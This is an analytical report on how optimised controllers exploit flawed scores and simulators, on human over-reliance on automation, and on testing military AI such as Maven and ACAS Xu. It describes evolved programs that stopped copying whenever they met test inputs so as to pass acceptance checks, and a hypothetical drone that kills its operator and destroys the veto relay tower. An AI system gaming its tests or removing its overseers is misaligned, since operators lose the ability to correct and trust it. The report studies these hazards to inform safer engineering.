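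In other cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers could not detect the problem from the score alone. Marc Schoenauer and others used evolutionary search to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each structure by a standard criterion in geology. They were delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and found them absurd. In another project, a change to a simulator had disabled the main motor of a robot arm. The search still produced controllers that reached the target, by whipping the elbow round so that the whole arm turned. The main clue was that training took five times as long as before. If the researchers had recorded only whether the arm reached its target, they could easily have missed the fault.

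### Wrong objectives and faulty simulators

Feldt's scoring formula was reasonable and his simulator was faulty. The reverse also happens, and it calls for different checks.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to walk, he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted, which carried them further. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified objective. The score did not distinguish falling from walking, though the simulated physics was fine, since tall objects do gain speed as they fall. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

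Correcting an objective can create a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. The search produced long poles with a heavy top, which toppled head first and swung their feet into the air. They scored almost ten times better, and only their movements showed that they weren't jumping.

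Sims also tried to evolve swimmers, and here the simulator was to blame. It used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This works well for slow movement. For fast movement the errors build up, as they do in the textbook case of a weight on a spring. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, every step multiplies its energy by

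1 + (ωΔt)²

Over 100 steps, the energy grows by about 1% when ωΔt is 0.01 and by about 170% when it is 0.1. Sims's creatures were more complex than simple springs, but those that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from the same kind of error and moved through the water at impossible speeds.

A twitching swimmer would get nowhere in a real tank, so testing it on hardware, or in a simulator that someone else wrote, would expose the problem. A falling creature would fall in the real world too, so a hardware test would confirm its high score. Someone who knows the purpose has to look at what the controller does to catch a wrong objective. For example, if engineers scored an aircraft controller only on how closely the aircraft keeps to its route, the controller could score very well while making constant small control movements that wear out the actuators, and it would behave the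 same way in flight.

An acceptance test can also unintentionally become part of the objective. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs in a simulated world, wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

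Ofria then randomised the test inputs to match the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and programs now evolved that performed them only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment. Deleting the programs that looked fast in the test had left those whose speed did not show there, so no intent to deceive was required. Engineers who retrain a flight controller until some version passes a fixed acceptance test run a similar risk, although they make far fewer attempts than Ofria's system did.

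### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020 to see whether AI could fly close-range air combat. Programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, with the pilot flying in a virtual-reality simulator (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*).

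Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning. The program repeatedly attacked head-on with its gun, which the Air Force's training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. Two aircraft 800 metres apart, flying towards each other at 200 metres per second each, meet in two seconds.

It is debatable whether this was an unintended method. The contest did not include the Air Force's rule, so the program did what its designers had trained it to do, which was to win. That rule is also meant for training, and a pilot at war might take the shot. Still, an air force normally wants its aircraft back, and if the score doesn't penalise near-collisions, training does not discourage them. Commanders might reasonably accept more risk with a cheap uncrewed aircraft than with a crewed one, but someone has to decide that and build it into the score.

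The simulation also gave the program the opponent's exact position and speed throughout. The program therefore worked from the true state x in the control loop, whereas a real aircraft has only an estimate x̂ from radar and other sensors, which clouds or jamming can spoil. The result supports Goecks and colleagues' conclusion that AI can manoeuvre an aircraft with a precision that may surpass human ability. It is weak evidence about combat with real sensors, although learned programs have since flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, with safety pilots on board. Five rounds against one pilot are also a small sample. If the rounds were independent, a program with a 55% chance of winning each would win 5–0 about one time in twenty.

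Goecks and colleagues also mention that Walsh and others compared ten games with ten military command processes. Walsh's group concluded that the real tasks differ greatly from the games, mostly because games have fixed rules, which AI programs regularly exploit.

### A thought experiment reported as a test

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He later said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. In his account, the drone killed its operator, who kept vetoing attacks. When it then lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the vetoes. News outlets reported this as a simulation that had gone wrong, but the Air Force denied having run any such simulation, so the story is not evidence of how any drone behaves.

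The story's reasoning is valid for the score it assumes. If the drone can reach N sites and the operator vetoes a fraction q of the attacks, an obedient drone earns N(1 − q) points and a drone without an operator earns N. But an optimiser could find this method only if the simulator let the drone destroy the operator or the tower and then continue attacking without approval. Engineers could remove this incentive by awarding points only for attacks that the operator had approved, though as Krcah found, a corrected score may have other loopholes.

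Real experiments are better evidence for the same mechanism, but they don't provide a rate either. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions that researchers volunteered. They judge that evolutionary search probably surprises its users most often through a gap between the intended and the actual objective. This is informed opinion, since nobody recorded how many experiments ran without an exploit. They also say that scientific papers tend to present the final successful experiment and leave out earlier failed attempts, and the collection could not include exploits that nobody noticed. The true rate could be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest. None of the cases described here involved an aircraft in service.

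### Preparing a controller for real flight

Researchers who want to use evolved controllers on real machines have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Jakobi (1997) proposed a way to build simulators so that controllers evolved in them also work in reality. The designer decides which features of the simulator correspond to the real world and varies the rest at random from trial to trial. A controller that depends on an accident of the simulation then does badly on average. With Sims's swimmers, varying the length of the time step would probably have made twitching less reliable. The method would have helped less with Feldt's overflow, unless it also varied how the computer stored forces. It would not have helped with the creatures that fell over, because gravity also makes things fall in the real world.

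Another approach is to keep several scores separate. Barlow (2004), in *Design of Autonomous Navigation Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, used four scores to evolve controllers for fixed-wing drones. The controllers had to locate a source of electromagnetic energy, fly to it efficiently and circle it. Separate scores let designers see when a controller does well on one requirement at the expense of another, which a single total can hide. But all four of Barlow's scores came from flight simulations, so one simulator error could distort several scores.

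Barlow and Oh argue that engineers must test evolved controllers extensively in simulation before transferring them to real vehicles, because a poor controller can damage an aircraft. The choice of conditions matters, because a controller that has to cope with varied conditions has less opportunity to rely on one convenient situation than one that always starts from the same point in still air. Bourmistrova and Khantsis applied evolutionary methods to flight control in *Genetic Programming in Application to Flight Control System Design Optimisation*. For one such task, landing a small drone on the deck of a frigate, engineers designed for an uncertain starting point, turbulence, sensor noise and the movement of the ship.

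Engineers can also leave the controller unchanged and use the optimiser to search for the conditions in which the controller does worst, such as a particular combination of gust, speed and ship movement. The optimiser's tendency to find bugs, which is a nuisance in training, is useful here. Lehman and colleagues write that the overflow led to ideas about using evolutionary search to test software, and that Feldt's papers on the subject were important early works in what became a separate field.

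Some early results came from aviation software. Feldt describes a tool by Michael and McGraw that searched for inputs to exercise every branch and condition in a program. On a 2,046-line program from an autopilot, an evolutionary algorithm did best of the methods they tried, and random testing did worst as programs became more complex. But such a search needs a definition of failure, and it will miss the behaviour that matters if that definition has the same gap as the original score. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise engineers to check regularly what their simulated solutions do, and to supervise carefully any use in real systems.

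Reading the code may not help the supervisor much. Feldt found that evolved programs use programming constructs in unfamiliar ways and can be very hard to understand, and he doubted that people would be willing to trust them. He noted that people routinely trust systems they don't understand, though usually somebody understands them. He concluded that evolved software was not an option for dependable systems without severe restrictions on which parts of the system it could affect.

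## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automation

In experiments on supervising automation, people often rely on an automatic aid even after the experimenter has warned them that it makes mistakes. Feldt, by contrast, doubted that people would trust software they could not understand.

In a typical experiment, volunteers supervise an automatic system that fails at moments the researchers choose. Because the researchers know about every failure, they can measure d, the chance that someone catches an error, which is rarely possible in a real cockpit or command post. The aids were conventional or scripted automation, including one that researchers described to participants as AI. The experiments therefore measure how people treat automation, not how well learned software performs.

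### Steady reliability and missed failures

Psychologists call it "complacency" when a person monitors an automatic system less closely than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the best-known demonstration. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be the same experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a short report for the US Navy.

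Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press a key.

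One group supervised an automatic monitor with constant reliability. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people, and nine of the 16 for the others. For a second group, the monitor alternated between these two levels from block to block. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block onwards the second group caught significantly more of the faults the monitor missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

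Within the steady group, people whose system missed seven faults in every block were not significantly better at catching them than people whose system missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who supervise automation of constant reliability form a fixed opinion early on of how well it works, then stop checking it. That may be right, but if the groups were equal in size, only six people were tested at each constant level, and an experiment that small could easily fail to detect a moderate difference.

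The steady group did no better at the joystick or fuel tasks, so neglecting the gauges gave them no benefit that the researchers measured. This weakens the defence that participants were sensibly directing their limited attention to the tasks the automation didn't help with.

Competing work seems to be essential to the effect. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Participants who also had other tasks missed failures because they were busy, whereas Bainbridge's argument about vigilance concerned people with too little to do. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that it occurs in experts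 as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Missed events and false instructions

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, when the user misses a problem that the aid did not report, and errors of commission, when the user follows its wrong recommendation.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. It appears to be the one that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They had to track a target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever they passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka's team told them that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and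 map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the people with the aid followed all six.

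However, people with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for unaided people in the third row is inferred by subtracting the other two figures from the total.

| Type of event | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
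| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students handle about 11 more events correctly but led them to mishandle about six others. A supervisor who followed every correct prompt and caught every error that the unaided group caught would have scored nearly 95, so the students lost more than half of the aid's possible benefit.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the difference in performance with and without the aid should raise alarm about cockpit design. Whether it should depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally bad, but the same students do better without it if following a false instruction does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as any other error. In a targeting cell, following a false instruction might mean attacking the wrong building, and the ratio could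 be far higher.

The balance also depends on how often the aid is wrong, which was 12% of the time here. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would stop improving the total score once it was wrong about 20% of the time. They probably would not behave exactly the same way, since people who notice many errors may become more careful. In a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found a similar trade-off across earlier experiments, in which more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed.

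Excessive faith in the machine does not fully explain these errors, because the students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed about 81%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

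### Professional pilots

Students have little experience and no licence to lose, so professionals might behave differently. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots used airline-type automation in simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make both kinds of error. An opportunity for a commission error arises when other instruments contradict an automated indication, such as a fire warning for an engine whose temperature is normal.

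The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they reanalyzed the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is weak evidence that feeling accountable improves performance, because conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. If so, telling pilots to feel responsible would change nothing.

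Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. When the automation indicated a problem, some later described seeing the other signs that would normally accompany it. Similarly, a reviewer may sincerely report having checked a recommendation against a second source when no such confirmation existed. An audit of supervision therefore has better evidence in a record of what the reviewer opened and when than in the reviewer's recollection.

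### Identifying aircraft with advice from "AI"

In the cockpit experiments, people monitored a process, but decision-support systems more often present a recommendation for someone to accept or reject. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested responses to such recommendations among about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

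Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided from its features whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In most of these they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

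Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

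The curve is not very strong evidence of automation bias. It counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Its upper end depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have got 50%. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has "undergone extensive testing". People who did well in practice relied on advice less. Those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong.

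For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

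This experiment is the most relevant to military decision support, and it gives some reason for optimism. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and had a practice score of 77%, against 52% for the public. But neither AI background nor practice score significantly predicted errors in the statistical model, so the cause remains unclear. Also, the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

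### Remedies

Adding a second person is perhaps the most natural remedy. Skitka tested it with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on four flights with the same sort of aid as before. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people had each independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time.

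The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do and was looking at the same display. Those conditions are fairly realistic for a co-pilot, who has other duties, but the experiment doesn't show that a second reviewer with a separate source of information and no other tasks would be useless. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors, though it included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

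Skitka's team tested written and spoken reminders in the same experiment. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. A briefing that explained automation bias and how to avoid it helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 false instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after the normal training. The briefing did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, probably because a false instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid has missed.

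Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In their account, complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people distribute attention. Telling a busy operator to check the instruments doesn't increase the attention they have available. Skitka's briefing is a partial exception, and it suggests that specific warnings about false instructions are worth giving even if they are far from sufficient.

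On this account, reducing the operator's other work should help more than urging the operator to be vigilant. Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people detected failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task supports this. The remedy is expensive, because organisations often buy automation so that one person can do several jobs.

Bainbridge's remedy of having operators do the task by hand from time to time has some experimental support. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* includes an experiment in which 18 young adults had one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes and then did it by hand again, repeating this cycle four times. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill when manual control returned. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*,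 a computer simulation of an operator's behaviour, describes intermittent return to manual control as an established way to prevent complacency. For a targeting staff, the equivalent would be to have analysts regularly build part of a target list without the software, although this extrapolates from laboratory tasks with joysticks and gauges.

Some other popular proposals have much less evidence behind them, at least from these experiments:

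- **An independent judgment first.** Everyone in the aircraft identification tests answered before seeing the advice. They followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students, who followed 65% of false instructions. But the tasks were very different, and no comparison group saw the advice first, so nobody can say how much the order mattered.
- **Planted errors.** Managers could insert known errors to keep reviewers alert. None of the experiments tested this directly, but the steady group in the gauge experiment is a discouraging precedent, because people who faced seven missed faults in every block stayed as complacent as those who faced two. In that experiment an overlooked fault simply corrected itself after ten seconds. Planted errors might work better if they varied in frequency and reviewers learned which ones they had missed.
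- **Displays of uncertainty.** Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were responding sensibly to what they had been told. However, the advice was equally likely to be right in both cases, so paying attention to the label could not make them more accurate. A display that gives a well-founded confidence figure for each case might do so, but that would need a separate experiment.
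- **A slower tempo.** In the nine-country survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the finding that designs work best when they get users to think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations of the software's reasoning can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

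### Failure rates and the opposite error

In all of these experiments, the automation failed far more often than a working system would. The more reliable gauge monitor still missed 12 faults an hour, and Skitka's aid made about 11 errors an hour. Researchers need frequent failures because they can't keep volunteers in a laboratory for months to wait for one.

The high failure rates probably make the experiments underestimate complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues expected it to be a problem even at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. However, professionals have training, procedures and a strong personal interest in not crashing, so the experiments may overestimate their complacency in other respects. Skitka's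 students could check the aid against gauges that were always right, whereas a target analyst rarely has anything comparable. It would therefore be unwise to apply the 65% or 8.3% figure to an actual command post.

Supervisors can also err by rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that this error was much more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. If so, efforts to make people more sceptical could easily do more harm than good.

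But that comparison looks doubtful. The paper describes it as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Participants received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, so the 702 members of the public should have had roughly 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 1,592, and the cadets' total matches similarly. The figures therefore probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, participants who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed may have been counted as rejecting good advice, which would make the true rate of aversion much lower. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

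In Skitka's first experiment, a student who ignored the aid completely would presumably have scored about as well as the unaided group, which did worse by five events in 100 than the students who relied on the aid too much. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a practical example from US aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, they must still monitor the launch closely.

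## Tests and proofs before use: image recognition and collision avoidance

Supervisors catch only some of an automatic system's mistakes, so safety depends heavily on what engineers find before the system is used. This is especially true of learned software, whose rules nobody can read. Engineers judge a program that recognises military targets in images mainly by testing it on pictures whose contents they already know. They can sometimes go further with a small network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and prove that a statement about its output holds for every input in a given range.

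### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

An image classifier usually outputs a confidence figure along with its answer. In the most common design, the network calculates a raw score z for each category on its list, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Suppose the raw scores for a picture are 4 for "missile launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "empty ground". The confidence in "missile launcher" is then about 94%. The formula only compares the categories with one another and does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data.

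An unfamiliar picture can even raise the confidence. Training makes the raw scores sensible for the kinds of picture in the training data but does little to control them for other kinds. If a new camera angle happens to double all three scores, the confidence rises to 99.7%, even though the answer is no better supported.

The US Air Force ran into this problem with an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well at first, when its sensor viewed the scene at an angle and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, though its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm (Defense One, *This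 Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, 13 December 2021).

These figures come from one official's spoken remarks, with no number of images or definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. Military Times repeated the 25% figure in March 2026 as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with a changed view, not use in the field.

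### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The table shows how testers check this. The figures are invented, but the totals match Simpson's.

| Stated confidence | Objects flagged | Correct, familiar view | Correct, new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 162 (27%) |
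| 85% | 300 | 255 (85%) | 69 (23%) |
| 75% | 100 | 75 (75%) | 19 (19%) |
| Average 90% | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 250 (25%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated for the familiar view and very badly calibrated for the new one. An operator sees the same confidence figures in both cases, so they can't tell from the figures that the classifier is failing. Raising the threshold hardly helps. If a commander accepts only flags with a confidence above 80%, about 92% of them are correct in the familiar view and 26% in the new one.

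Confirming extreme reliability takes billions of hours, but ten pictures can expose an error this large. A classifier that is right 90% of the time will get five or fewer out of ten pictures right only about once in 600 attempts. One that is right 25% of the time will do so in 98 attempts out of 100.

But the ten pictures must come from the conditions in which the force will use the software, and someone must know from other evidence what each picture shows. Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles are hard to get. Researchers increasingly generate artificial pictures from real data. This may help, but if the real data come mostly from one viewpoint, the artificial pictures could be wrong in ways that no tester notices.

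### Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes Maven's target recognition from the Maven Smart System, a platform that displays the results alongside other intelligence (*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). The published accuracy figures are for recognition. Most became public through journalists, and they don't all measure the same thing.

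The earliest figure for how well Project Maven recognized people, vehicles and types of building is about 80%, from a week after combat trials began around December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* credits it to Defense One. However, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be right. If a program finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also flags 100 rocks as vehicles, 56% of its flags are wrong.

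The most widely quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times, citing the same report, says Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Neither source gives the analysts' rate in those conditions, which presumably also fell, so it's hard to say how much worse Maven was than the analysts.

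Software that is less accurate than analysts on average can still find objects they miss. If Maven misses 40% of objects and an analyst independently misses 16%, both together miss only about 6%. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This advantage disappears if the analyst looks only where the software has flagged something.

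Background seems to matter at least as much as weather. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models had a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review gives no dates for these tests. The summary of the Bloomberg report says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in early 2022 the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and that engineers retrained them overnight on new satellite images from Ukraine.

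*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. Assuming one real target per square kilometre, a 60% detection rate would mean that only about 6% of Maven's detections were correct, again because real targets are rare.

None of these accounts from 2026 gives a newer overall accuracy rate. CSIS says the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the measure it discusses is how few people a targeting cell needs. In the March 2026 interview, Manson said automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated. She also called for public examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

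People often cite a much older story, best treated as a legend, in place of this kind of evidence. An army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it worked perfectly until someone noticed that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The details vary between tellings, and nobody seems to have produced the original experiment. The mechanism is plausible, but the drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines illustrates it better, even as a second-hand report.

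### Checking a camera against geometry

Errors are easier to catch in a landing system than in a targeting program because the shape of a runway is known in advance. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used this to catch errors in flight. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and predicts the likely error in each coordinate as a standard deviation. Other software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation. On validation images, three versions of the network had average errors of between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. The version they examined for calibration was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%.

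Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may still assign high confidence to badly wrong estimates on unfamiliar images, so they adapted a check from satellite navigation. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits the network's estimates of the four runway corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and compares the two sets. In one case the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible position fitted all four corners, so the discrepancy was large. When the researchers introduced an error of the same size across their validation images, the faulty cases stood out clearly from the normal ones.

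The check has little information to spare. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two independent comparisons. If the predicted errors are right, the chance of a false alarm with two comparisons is

e^(−T/2)

where T is the alarm threshold. A false-alarm rate of one image in 1,000 requires a threshold of about 13.8. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the same threshold gives a false alarm on about one image in 120. At 30 images a second, with independent errors, there would be an alarm every four seconds instead of every 33. Larger predicted errors would prevent this, but they would also let more real faults through.

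The check's main weakness is errors that move all four corners together. If the network shifts the whole runway slightly to one side in the image, a slightly different heading fits the corners almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated. This is a common-cause failure within a single image, and detecting it requires another instrument, such as a satellite-navigation receiver. They also tested only one kind of large error, and say that further studies need to validate the system on real-world images.

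### ACAS Xu and its table

Collision avoidance is easier to analyse, because it involves only a few numbers. ACAS X is a new family of systems designed to replace TCAS II, the current collision-avoidance system for crewed aircraft. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. About once a second, it takes the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, looks up a score for each possible advisory, and issues the one with the highest score. For turns, the possible advisories are "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right".

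Engineers calculate the scores in advance from a mathematical model of how encounters develop, but the scores are difficult to store. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that even a horizontal table reduced about 180-fold exceeds two gigabytes. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores, but a network that does so imperfectly might advise a turn towards the other aircraft.

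### Proving a property for every input

In 2017 Guy Katz and others published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about neural networks. It works on networks built from simple units, each of which outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger. Here is a tiny network with two such units:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by considering three cases. If x is below 0, y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, y equals x. If x is above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is 1. These cases cover every possible x, which trying a million values would not do.

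A network of 300 units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the statement, and rules out large groups of cases without checking each one. If no such input exists, the search proves the statement for the whole range.

Christensen and colleagues credit Reluplex with proving ten avoidance properties for early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. A proof is much stronger evidence than a test, although the computation required grows exponentially with network size.

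### Why the compressed system could still collide

A property of this kind covers a single decision, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of decisions, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the input to the next decision. Suppose two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approach head-on at 200 feet per second each, so they will meet in ten seconds. An aircraft that turns steadily left at three degrees per second will have moved about 510 feet sideways by then. If the advice alternates between left and right every second, it will have moved only about 50 feet. Every advisory in both sequences satisfies the rule "advise a turn when another aircraft is close ahead".

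This example is simplified, and the designers made the previous advisory one of the inputs partly to keep the advice consistent. But a proof about single decisions does not rule out such sequences. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop in their 2022 paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions, calculating which earlier situations could lead to one if the aircraft followed the network's advice. Where they could not rule out a collision, they made the calculation finer until they found encounters in which the original networks allowed one.

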